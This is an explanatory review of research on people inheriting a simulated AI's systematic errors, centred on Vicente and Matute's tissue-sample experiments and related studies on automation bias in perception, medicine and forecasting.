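# Vicente and Matute's finding that people inherit an AI's biases

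## The question and the simulated diagnosis task

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, psychologists at Deusto University in Bilbao, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) that people can adopt an AI's mistakes and keep making them. Some volunteers sorted images with advice from a simulated AI that got one kind of image wrong every time. After the advice stopped, they still misjudged that kind of image more often than people who had never seen the advice.

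A mistake of this sort is a bias in the technical sense, which is a systematic error that always goes in the same direction on the same kind of case. The word does not by itself imply a moral judgement. Vicente and Matute's simplest example is a program that consistently misidentifies one pattern of coloured pixels. They call the new effect "inheritance of AI bias", which means making an AI's systematic errors in one's own decisions after its advice has stopped.

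### What earlier work had left open

Researchers already knew that AI systems pick up biases from people. Developers often train these systems on records of past decisions, so if doctors have long misdiagnosed a disease whenever a certain feature was present, the system will tend to do so too. A badly chosen training target can also bias a system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, it systematically and unjustly passed them over.

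Researchers also knew that people follow wrong advice while they are looking at it. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In an experiment that Sánchez summarises, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

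Vicente and Matute started from a study of systematic errors in advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Among clinicians who saw no advice, the odds of sending the police to an African-American man were 0.84 times the odds for a white man, a ratio statistically indistinguishable from 1. Among clinicians who saw recommendations from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased, the ratio was 1.54. For Muslim men, compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention, the ratio was 0.85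 without advice and 1.49 with the biased advice. Non-experts showed much the same pattern.

The skew appeared when the model recommended an action ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and disappeared when it only flagged a risk of violence. But every participant who received advice had it on all eight calls, and the unaided decisions came from other people. Adam and colleagues therefore could not tell what the same clinician would do on a ninth call without the model.

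That ninth call matters in practice because it shows whether switching off a faulty system is enough to correct people's decisions. People who have adopted the system's error will keep making it without the system, and the records they produce may carry it into the next system trained on them. Deusto University warned of such a "dangerous loop" in its press statement, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd, who was not involved in the study, conjectured that officials in Santa Cruz, California, might have internalised the likely bias of the predictive policing software they had used for years before the city banned it in 2020.

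Vicente and Matute wrote that, to their knowledge, no empirical study had yet shown that people inherit an AI's biases. At least one earlier result comes close. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found that exposure to gender-biased search results led people to think and act in ways that reinforce inequality. But people bring ideas about gender to any experiment, so it is hard to tell whether an algorithm taught them a bias or strengthened one they already had. An invented disease avoids this problem because nobody has prior ideas about it.

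### The task

Vicente and Matute wanted a task that a newcomer could learn quickly but that still demanded attention. They borrowed the images that Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) used in *Are the symptoms really remitting?* to study why people credit useless treatments with cures. Each image is a 50 by 50 grid of 2,500 cells. Each cell is dark pink or light yellow, and the colours are arranged at random, so no two images are the same.

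The instructions presented each image as a tissue sample from a patient. Participants had to decide whether the sample showed "Lindsay Syndrome", the invented disease. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and negative if it had fewer. A random half of the participants got the reverse rule, so that the results would not depend on one colour looking more like illness than the other. The description below follows the first version.

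Participants first practised without any AI. They classified six samples in order of difficulty, one for each mix of colours in the experiment, and then the same six in random order. Vicente and Matute (2026) add, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, that in the first round participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and had to correct a wrong answer before going on. To pass, they had to classify at least five of the six samples correctly in the second round. Anyone who failed repeated the whole practice, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed again. Those who passed had therefore shown that they could apply the rule by themselves, although a person could pass while getting one mix wrong, including the one that mattered later. Random assignment should have spread such people about evenly across the groups.

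The main task had 60 samples, ten of each mix. Participants in the unassisted group saw only the sample. Participants in the assisted group saw the same samples, each with a label above it: an orange one reading POSITIVE or a blue one reading NEGATIVE. The researchers told Scientific American that they had introduced these as coming from a "diagnostic assistance system based on an artificial-intelligence (AI) algorithm". No such system existed. The labels were fixed in advance, and they followed this scheme:

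| Sample (% dark/% light) | Dark cells | Light cells | Correct answer | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 2,000 | 500 | positive | POSITIVE |
| 70/30 | 1,750 | 750 | positive | POSITIVE |
| 60/40 | 1,500 | 1,000 | positive | POSITIVE |
| 40/60 | 1,000 | 1,500 | negative | POSITIVE |
| 30/70 | 750 | 1,750 | negative | NEGATIVE |
| 20/80 | 500 | 2,000 | negative | NEGATIVE |

Each 40/60 sample has 1,000 dark cells and 1,500 light ones. Light cells are in the majority, so the correct answer is negative, but the label above the sample reads POSITIVE. The participant knows the rule and has to choose between following the label and following the evidence on the screen. This happened ten times, once for each 40/60 sample. The other 50 labels were all correct, which gave the supposed AI an accuracy of 83%.

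The errors were systematic, so a person could learn them as a pattern. In the last column of the table, the labels switch from positive to negative somewhere between 40% and 30% dark cells, while the true rule switches at 50%. All 60 labels fit a single rule with the wrong threshold. Ten errors scattered at random over the six mixes would have given the same accuracy but no consistent pattern for participants to learn. Vicente and Matute chose systematic errors because they expected them to affect people more deeply than occasional random ones.

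None of the 40/60 samples appeared in the first ten trials. As in the mammography experiment, the aim was to let participants develop some trust before the advice went wrong, since people who see a system fail at the outset may become less willing to follow it. The errors were therefore concentrated in the last 50 trials, where one label in five was wrong, a higher error rate than in the task as a whole.

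Reversing the colours also changed the type of error the supposed AI made. For participants who took dark cells as the sign of disease, the wrong label on the 40/60 sample was a false positive, which diagnosed a healthy patient as ill. For those who took light cells as the sign, the same sample was positive but labelled NEGATIVE, so the supposed AI missed the disease. The 2023 experiments therefore pooled two biases that a doctor would regard very differently.

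A task that people hardly need help with is useful for studying reliance on AI, because on a hard task it is often sensible to defer. Someone who can judge 60% of cases correctly does better by following an adviser who is right on 83%, despite the adviser's errors. Here the participants could do better alone, and they had the information they needed to check each label. The easy task also gives a clean baseline. If unassisted people make almost no errors on the 40/60 samples, the extra errors of assisted people must come from the labels. The researchers could also mark every decision right or wrong, whereas Adam and colleagues had no correct answer for each call and could detect bias only as a difference between groups of callers. And since the rule never changes, ignorance of it cannot explain why a person keeps making the error after the labels have gone.

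The task's simplicity makes it less like real medicine. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, told Scientific American that the design was "almost flawless" as psychology but had very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology agreed about the limits and said that the premise did not match medical imaging. Radiologists have no rule as simple as counting colours, and they have years of training that these volunteers lacked. The task cannot show how those differences would change the result.

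### Errors while the labels were on screen

The first of the three 2023 experiments showed the assisted group the AI's labels on all 60 trials. It therefore tested for automation bias, because if nobody followed the wrong labels, there would be no bias to inherit. Vicente and Matute recruited 171 psychology students, with an average age of 18, and excluded two, leaving 85 in the assisted group and 84 in the unassisted group. Their rules excluded anyone who failed the practice or misclassified more than half of the 60 samples. The second rule did not remove people for trusting the AI, because a student who copied every label would have made only ten errors.

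On the ten wrongly labelled samples, assisted students made 2.21 errors on average and unassisted students 0.69. If the labels had no effect, a gap of that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. (A table in the same paper gives error rates of 19% and 6%, slightly below the 22% and 7% that these means imply, but the contrast is the same.) The 60/40 samples were just as close to an even split but carried correct labels, and assisted students misclassified about 1% of them and unassisted students about 3%. So the assisted students could tell a 60% share from a 40% share, and the wrong labels tripled their errors on the 40/60 samples.

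Vicente and Matute report an effect size of d = 0.586. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ within the groups. Here the difference is 1.52 errors and the standard deviation, pooled over both groups, is about 2.59, which gives 0.59. This is a medium effect by the usual convention.

The errors were concentrated in some participants. In the assisted group, the standard deviation was 3.17, larger than the mean of 2.21. Since nobody can make fewer than zero errors, a spread that wide requires many students at or near zero and a smaller number far above the average. If every assisted student had had the same 22% chance of error on each of the ten samples, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.3. The unassisted group showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard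 deviation of 1.83. A few of those students got these samples wrong repeatedly, though they saw no misleading label.

The paper's summary, that "a large part" of the assisted group reproduced the AI's bias, therefore overstates the effect. It would be fairer to say that the assisted students went against the wrong label nearly eight times out of ten on average, and that some followed it much more often than others.

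Trust may help explain which assisted students made more errors on the 40/60 samples. When participants rated the AI after the task, those students tended to judge it more helpful (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more accurate (0.56). They also expressed more confidence in medical AI generally (0.47). Vicente and Matute read this as a sign that trust leads people to comply. But because the ratings came last, the correlations could also arise if students who followed the labels without checking the cells didn't notice the mistakes and so rated the AI as accurate.

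## What people did once the AI was switched off

In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute tested whether the errors continued after the AI's labels were removed. They recruited 199 adults through the platform Prolific, and publicly registered the design and their predictions before collecting the data. As before, one group (100 people) sorted 60 samples with the AI's labels and the other (99 people) sorted the same 60 without them. Everyone then sorted 25 more samples without labels, including five 40/60 samples and five of a new, ambiguous kind with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

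While the labels were on screen, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples and the unassisted group 6%. After the labels were removed, the rates were 18% and 5%. The gap between the groups therefore shrank by a little over half, but the remaining gap was statistically significant (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the labels had no lasting effect).

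As in the first experiment, the errors were concentrated in some people. The standard deviation was 31 percentage points, nearly twice what it would be if everyone were equally likely to make the error. Some people must therefore have kept making the AI's error on most of these samples, while many others made it rarely or never.

Lucía Vicente describes the experiments more fully in her doctoral thesis, *Herencia del sesgo* (Vicente Holgado, 2024). She reports that 24% of the assisted group said afterwards that they had received no recommendations. Some may have thought the question referred only to the last phase. The main results did not change when she repeated the analyses without these people.

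### The ambiguous samples

The rule does not cover samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and the AI had never labelled one. Vicente and Matute used these samples to see whether the bias would spread to new cases. The AI's systematic error amounted to treating a mostly light sample as mostly dark, whichever colour stood for the disease, so they counted how often each person put an evenly split sample in the "mostly dark" category.

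Out of five samples, the assisted group did so 2.91 times on average and the unassisted group 2.15 times. Chance would give 2.5. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.011) but small, and the unassisted group fell below 2.5 by almost as much as the assisted group rose above it. Taken alone, the assisted group's average is not clearly different from chance. Vicente Holgado advised caution about this result until another experiment had repeated it.

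If people had answered by tossing a coin for each of the five ambiguous samples, the standard deviation would have been 1.1, but in both groups it was about 2. So most people tended to stick to one answer for ambiguous samples rather than guess afresh each time. Earlier contact with the AI made that answer more likely to be "mostly dark".

### Changing the order

In the third experiment, also preregistered, all 197 participants worked through 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the researchers randomized which phase came first. Ten of the 40 samples in each phase were 40/60, so the AI was wrong on one label in four, up from one in six before. This time the researchers announced clearly, with pictures, when the AI was on and when it was off.

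They expected that people who had first practised alone would resist the wrong labels better. The table shows what happened in both experiments.

| Experiment and group | Errors on 40/60 samples, first phase | Errors on 40/60 samples, second phase | Ambiguous samples answered in line with the AI's bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI first | 35% (AI on) | 18% (AI off) | 2.91 |
| 2, never any AI | 6% | 5% | 2.15 |
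| 3, AI first | 37% (AI on) | 33% (AI off) | 3.72 |
| 3, AI second | 7% (AI off) | 37% (AI on) | 2.65 |

People who first practised alone classified 93% of the 40/60 samples correctly, but when the AI's labels appeared, they made errors on 37% of them, the same rate as people who had the AI from the start. This may be because nobody told them how well they had done, so a person who had just classified ten of these samples correctly had no proof of their accuracy to weigh against the AI's label.

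The people who started with the AI made nearly as many errors after it was switched off (33%) as the other group made while looking at the wrong labels (37%). They also chose "mostly dark" for the ambiguous samples more often than the assisted group in the second experiment had, and this time their average was clearly above chance. Fatigue is unlikely to have raised the later error rate. The third experiment had no group that worked alone throughout to rule this out, but the unassisted group in the second experiment sorted 85 samples and its error rate stayed at 5% to 6%.

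The drop from 37% to 33% was small but may have been real. Vicente and Matute divided the 40/60 samples into blocks of five and compared the last block with the AI to the first block without it. They found no significant decrease (p = 0.085) and concluded that the participants had reproduced the AI's errors. But their test included a correction for comparing every pair among eight averages (two groups in four blocks each). Without the correction, the same test statistic gives a p of about 0.005, so a researcher who had planned only this comparison would have reported a significant drop.

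The phase averages also understate how much errors fell when the AI was switched off. Errors rose during the assisted phase, so by its end the rate was above the 37% average, and the fall was larger than the four-point difference between the averages. The third experiment therefore shows strong persistence, but it doesn't show that switching off the AI had no effect.

It is also unclear why the errors persisted more strongly than in the second experiment. The AI was less accurate, the assisted phase was shorter, and the announcements were new. Any of these could have contributed, or the difference could be partly due to chance.

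### Why the errors persisted

Vicente and Matute weigh two explanations for the mistakes people made once the AI was switched off. One is that attention takes time to recover, so people who had relied on the labels did not return at once to the slower work of examining the cells. The other is that people had learned a new criterion from the labels and now grouped a sample with 40% dark cells with the mostly dark ones.

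Slow recovery of attention does not fully explain the errors on the 40/60 samples. It should also have made people struggle with the 60/40 samples, which are just as close to an even split. But in the unaided phase, people who had used the AI misclassified only 2% of the 60/40 samples in the second experiment and 1% in the third, slightly fewer than people who had not yet seen any labels. Errors should also have faded as attention returned. The second experiment had too few unaided 40/60 samples to check this, but the third had ten, and Vicente Holgado found no decline from the first five to the last five. Finally, inattention does not explain why people leaned towards the AI's side on ambiguous samples. Explaining that requires assuming that they carried over the AI's answers, which is already a form of learning.

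Vicente Holgado considers a related idea called overshadowing, in which a vivid cue can hinder learning about a duller one beside it. The bright labels may have kept assisted participants from getting practice at judging the cells. This explanation fails for the same reasons, since too little practice should cause errors on all the difficult samples, and those errors should decrease with more practice.

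A learned criterion fits the evidence better. It explains why people made errors on one kind of sample, why the errors persisted, and why people's answers were also biased on ambiguous samples, which have even more dark cells than the 40/60 ones. It also fits the paper's error rates for the third experiment. People who had started with the AI misclassified 5% of the 30/70 samples after it was off, though the AI had always labelled these correctly. Among people who had not yet used the AI, the rate was close to zero. If the AI had moved people's dividing line from 50% dark cells to somewhere between 30% and 40%, the 30/70 samples would lie near the line, where mistakes are likely, and the 60/40 samples would lie further from it. The differences are small, and Vicente and Matute did not analyse them separately.

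Participants could have learned a new criterion without forgetting the rule. People judge the majority of 2,500 cells by eye rather than by counting, and a run of confident labels could change what a dark majority looks like to them while they still believe they are following the original instructions. Some participants may instead have decided that the AI knew something they did not. The experiments recorded only the answers, which would be the same in both cases.

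A third possibility is that assisted participants kept giving the wrong answer to stay consistent with their own earlier decisions. By the time the AI was switched off, they had seen wrong labels, and many had also given the wrong answer themselves several times. This explanation is an inference from the design, and Vicente and Matute did not test it.

Some research on perception makes this plausible. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, asked people to categorise a visual stimulus by its orientation and then estimate that orientation. Their estimates tended to agree with the category they had already chosen. But both judgements were about the same stimulus, so this is only weak evidence about how people judge a series of different samples.

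If people were trying to stay consistent with their own earlier answers, the results would look almost the same as if they had learned a criterion. Someone who has been calling 40/60 samples mostly dark can hardly call a 50/50 sample mostly light without contradiction. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the people in the third experiment who worked alone first. Their answers had been nearly perfect, but that did not stop them from following the labels once the labels appeared. Still, the wish to be consistent might guide people when there is no label, even if it is too weak to outweigh a visible one.

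An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some participants view the labelled samples without answering, then classify new ones alone. If they also made the AI's errors, seeing the labels would be enough to cause those errors. This matters in practice because many people read an AI's conclusions without having to act on each one.

### Noticing mistakes and trusting the AI

Realising that the AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to protect people from inheriting its bias. The effect appeared in both the second and third experiments, although 58% of the assisted group in the second and 80.7% of all participants in the third said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's advice.

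These percentages do not by themselves show that the people who noticed errors were the ones who copied them. In the second experiment, the 42% who noticed nothing could have produced all the assisted group's errors. But in the third, only 19.3% noticed nothing, so even if they had followed every wrong label, they would have accounted for an error rate of 19%. The actual rate with the AI on was 37%, so at least about half of the errors came from people who said they had noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong.

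People could plausibly have noticed the AI's mistakes and still repeated them. They were asked only at the end, in a yes-or-no question, whether they had noticed any. Someone could have seen two or three wrong labels without working out that the AI failed on one particular mix of colours, and so would not have known which labels to distrust. Others may have spotted the pattern only after following it for a while. Vicente and Matute did not report error rates separately for those who noticed and those who did not, so the experiments don't show whether noticing helped.

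People's trust in the AI was not consistently related to their errors. In the second experiment, as in the first, people who made more errors with the AI on rated it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.64) and more accurate (0.61). Vicente Holgado found weaker correlations for errors made after it was switched off (0.39 and 0.37). In the third experiment, the correlations were close to zero.

Vicente and Matute suggest that prior trust mattered less in the third experiment, but the way the correlation was calculated could also explain the result. The reported p-values imply that the calculation covered all 197 participants, and the paper does not specify which phase's errors it used. If it used the first phase, half of the participants had made their errors before seeing any label, and including them could have hidden a real link between trust and errors. The correlations appeared again in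 all three experiments of Vicente and Matute's later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*.

The ratings again came too late to show that trust caused the errors. This weakens the connection Scientific American drew between the correlations and Celeste Kidd's view that the more intelligent people judge a source to be, the more it influences them. Kidd may be right, but testing her view here would require measuring trust before the first label appears, or changing it experimentally.

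The magazine also suggested that people may absorb an AI's bias unconsciously. The experiments did not measure awareness of the bias. But in the second experiment, people who made more unaided errors also tended to report relying on the AI's recommendations earlier (a correlation of 0.46), so they were at least partly aware of that reliance.

### How far the results reach

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments tested this only over minutes. According to Vicente Holgado, a whole session, including the practice and the final questions, took about ten minutes in the second experiment and twelve in the third. The unaided phase followed the assisted one directly. The researchers did not retest anyone the next day, and the bias might have faded by then. It might also grow stronger in someone who uses the same system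 for years.

Other features of the experiment probably made participants more likely to keep making the AI's error. After the practice, the labels were the only outside information they received about the right answers. A doctor may eventually see a biopsy result or a patient who returns with worse symptoms, though this feedback is often late or missing. The participants received £1 for taking part, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. People with more at stake might have checked the samples more carefully, with or without the AI.

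The participants were also lay people. This was Joseph Kvedar's main reservation, and Keith Dreyer shared it. Both told Scientific American that they found the work interesting but not surprising. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University who was also not involved in the study, saw "real novelty" in the finding that people might keep reproducing an AI's bias when they are no longer using it. She thought it suggested that even limited contact with a faulty system can have lasting effects. The novelty is hard to dispute, but a twelve-minute session can't show that the effects last.

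Vicente and Matute reply that they simplified the task on purpose, to study the basic psychological processes. This is a good defence of the experiments as a test of whether people can inherit an AI's biases, but it does not help estimate how often radiologists do.

Vicente et al. (2025), who repeated the task with medical students, argue that if a flawed AI can mislead people on something this simple, the effect could be even stronger in complex decisions. This is reasonable for automation bias, since people have more reason to defer when they are unsure, but it is less certain for inheritance. To carry an AI's error into their own later decisions, people have to pick up its pattern, and the pattern in this task was about as simple as it could be, because the AI was wrong every time about one mix of two colours. A diagnostic system might fail only when several features of a scan occur together.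 Its users could follow the bad advice every time and still not learn enough of the pattern to repeat the error without the AI.

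## Repetitions and tests by other methods

The 2023 results came from two researchers and one task. Later studies changed the participants, the task or the setting, but few kept the step of testing people after the AI was removed, which matters most for showing inheritance.

### The same task with medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 medical students, half of them assisted by the AI. The students were in their first or third year and just under 20 years old on average. The procedure followed the second 2023 experiment, again with five 40/60 samples and five ambiguous ones in the unaided phase. The researchers thought medical students might feel more responsible for a diagnosis than online volunteers, and so might rely less on the AI.

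| Samples and phase | Assisted group | Unassisted group |
|---|---|---|
| 40/60, errors with the AI on | 35% | 1% |
| 40/60, errors with the AI off | 26% | 1% |
| Other clear samples, errors with the AI on | about 0% | 1% |
| Other clear samples, errors with the AI off | about 0% | 2% |
| Ambiguous, answers in line with the AI's bias, AI off | 76% | 39% |

With the labels on screen, the students made errors on 35% of the 40/60 samples, the same rate as the online volunteers in 2023. Without assistance, students got only 1% of these samples wrong, compared with 5% to 6% for volunteers. Being better at the task apparently did not make people more willing to overrule the labels. Once the labels were gone, the students' error rate was 26%, between the 18% and 33% found in the two earlier experiments.

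On the ambiguous samples, the gap between the groups was 37 percentage points, much larger than the gap of about 15 points in the second 2023 experiment.

Judging by these figures, some assisted students who classified the 40/60 samples correctly had probably still moved their dividing line a little, enough to affect an evenly split sample. If 26% of the assisted students had taken over the AI's rule completely and the rest had learned nothing from it, the first group would always have called an ambiguous sample "mostly dark", and the others would have done so 39% of the time, like the unassisted students. The average would then have been 55%, well short of the observed 76%. The same calculation for the second 2023 experiment gives 53% against an observed 58%, so the evidence there for such small shifts is weak.

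In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at the University of Granada, criticise the significance tests for treating every answer as independent, although each student gave many. Five answers from one student carry less information than five answers from five students. The main result still holds. In the worst case, where each student made the error on all five unaided 40/60 samples or on none, the comparison would be between about 11 students out of 43 and almost none out of 43. Chance would produce a difference that large in well under one in a hundred experiments. The result for the ambiguous samples also holds under this check.

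Vicente and colleagues' smaller claim, that the AI's correct advice had a lasting benefit, does not hold up. They base it on the assisted students doing slightly better on the other samples even after the AI was off. But the unassisted group's 2% error rate amounts to about 13 wrong answers out of 645, which two or three students could have given between them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that even if the benefit is real, a single shifted threshold could produce both the benefit and the harm without the students having become any better at judging colours.

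The student study shows that the effect is not limited to psychology students and online volunteers. It provides little evidence about clinical expertise, because no medical course covers an invented disease. It is also not independent, since Vicente and Matute were two of its four authors and used the same images and the same kind of fixed labels.

Federico Cabitza, another of the four, has since worked with Vicente on a less transparent task. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from this experiment, in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with one of the criteria hidden from them. Students who had received only AI advice later classified 48% of the hidden-criterion cases correctly on their own, compared with 56% for those who had also been told after each case whether they and the AI were right. The higher score may reflect learning, or only a greater readiness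 to answer "positive", which was correct for every one of these cases. On the remaining cases, the students given feedback did slightly worse than the advice-only group (74% against 78%). The experiment leaves open whether people can absorb a subtler pattern than a mix of two colours.

### Other tasks in another laboratory

The best independent evidence comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a University College London study with three main experiments that used quite different tasks. In one experiment, the AI had learned its bias from people.

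They began by showing 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asking whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then judged faces alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next they judged 300 more groups, each time giving an answer, seeing the network's answer and then having the chance to change theirs. Their initial answers to each group became more biased as the session went on, averaging 56.3% "more sad" overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

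Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise (51.5%, against 50.6% beforehand). But the human partners were less biased than the network, choosing "more sad" about 55% of the time, so there was less bias to pick up. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI, Glickman and Sharot switched the descriptions. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, participants' "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. When they presented the network as a person, the share rose from 50.5% to 55.3%. Both the answers and the belief contributed to the bias.

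In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were going to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct. Another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. A third was just as inaccurate, but its errors went in both directions. With the biased algorithm, participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. In a follow-up with 50 people who saw only the biased algorithm, for five blocks, the bias reached 5 points and grew from block to block. The third algorithm produced no significant bias and did not make people less accurate. This supports Vicente and Matute's expectation that systematic errors affect people more deeply than random ones.

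In both tasks, people answered before they saw the AI's response to the same faces or dots, so they could not have copied it. They also started without a bias and moved away from their earlier answers towards the AI's, which counts against the idea that people merely stay consistent with themselves.

But the AI was still present and responded after every judgement, so it could renew the bias each time. These experiments therefore test learning during exposure. The dots experiment offers weak evidence about what happens after exposure ends. Its participants used all three algorithms in varying order, so many went from the biased one to another. Average bias under the other two algorithms was 1.2 to 1.3 points, not significantly above the starting level. Either little of the bias carried over, or the next algorithm's answers soon corrected it.

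Glickman and Sharot's third experiment measured judgement after exposure had ended. Participants repeatedly looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures, far above their share of the profession. When participants repeated the task, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that viewed abstract patterns showed no increase.

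These participants only looked at the AI's output and made no decisions about it, so seeing biased output can be enough to shift later judgements, at least for a stereotype. But using a stereotype makes the experiment a weaker test of inheritance, because the AI may have strengthened an association participants already had. Before they saw any pictures, they picked White men nearly twice as often as the 17% expected from choosing evenly among the six faces. There was also no strictly right or wrong answer. A study of political and social attitudes, published in Science Advances in March 2026, has the same limitations. According to The Transmitter, people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with the help of biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions and stayed there after the researchers had explained the bias.

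Accurate AI had the opposite effect. In the dots task, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with the accurate algorithm, again in answers they gave before seeing its response. So people may learn similarly from an AI whether it is right or wrong. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the influence was equal.

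The shifted dividing line that best explains the 2023 results has a counterpart in signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence they demand before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied it to 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones, then:

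- ability is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- the threshold is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from 50% on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones has an ability of 1.81 and a threshold of 0.38. If they start accepting 80% and 17%, their ability is still 1.80, but their threshold drops to 0.06. They are about as accurate as before, but they miss fewer real themes and accept more false ones.

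Benk and Miller found a change of this kind. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who received an AI's recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI, depending on the design. People whose AI helped them explore the evidence without recommending an answer had roughly the same threshold as those working alone. However, every assisted group had the AI throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the lower threshold persists after the advice stops. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the puzzles, a much lower level of expertise than professional training.

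### Clinics and forecasters

The clinical report closest to inheritance concerns one nurse practitioner. *When the Model Trains You* (2024), a case study in NEJM AI by Jethro Kwong and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, describes a model that predicted which children with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner, performed the ultrasounds and oversaw the model. According to the hospital's own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she noticed that she could anticipate how the model would classify a scan. The model was then in a silent trial, so its predictions did not guide anyone's care. Over three years, the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

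The researchers called this "induced belief revision" and attributed it to her repeated exposure to the model. Unlike the laboratory studies, the case involved a trained professional in a real clinic over several years. But it has no comparison group, and three more years of experience could also have made her more selective about scans. The hospital regards the change as beneficial, so the case is not an example of an inherited error, and the model had not been removed. Still, the case suggests that a professional can adopt a model's way of judging without being asked to follow it.

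Practising doctors showed a similar but smaller shift in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*. General practitioners estimated patients' risk of colorectal cancer before seeing the output of QCancer, a risk calculator. Their estimates differed from the calculator's by an average of 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Some doctors' comments suggested they knew they had learned from it. However, the researchers had not made the calculator systematically wrong, and because the comparison is between sessions, practice with the cases may explain part of the change.

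An observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, found that after doctors had begun using AI routinely, they detected fewer precancerous growths when working without it. This is evidence of harm, but it would fit a general loss of skill or attention. To show that the doctors had inherited the AI's biases, a study would have to find that they were now missing the particular growths that the AI tended to miss.

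Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for an AI's particular errors in human judgements. He compared three language models with the community forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another (0.77 on average), so people who consulted different models would mostly see the same mistakes. Spiro then measured how far the models and the human forecasters overestimated events in each of five subject areas. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and −0.28 afterwards.

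If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have risen. But it rests on only five points, one per subject area, and some summarise very few questions (six for health in the later period). The change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The high starting correlation is also hard to interpret, because the models had presumably learned from the same human writing that shaped the forecasters' views, so a shared error does not show who got it from whom.

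Spiro's other test followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Community forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, he found no significant influence of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find inherited errors. Its community forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models, and forecasters, unlike Vicente and Matute's participants, eventually learn whether they were right. Spiro did not know which forecasters had consulted a model, or whether they still had it open when they made their forecasts. His results therefore neither contradict nor support the laboratory effect, and there is still almost no field evidence for inherited errors.

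### Independent replication and duration

No research group without Vicente or Matute appears to have repeated the tissue-sample task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports experiments by the same two researchers. The lack of published failures is only mildly reassuring, because few groups seem to have tried, and failed attempts often go unpublished. Glickman and Sharot's work makes it unlikely that the whole effect is an accident of one laboratory or one set of images. But the evidence for the strongest result, that people keep making a newly learned error without the AI, still comes only from the original team.

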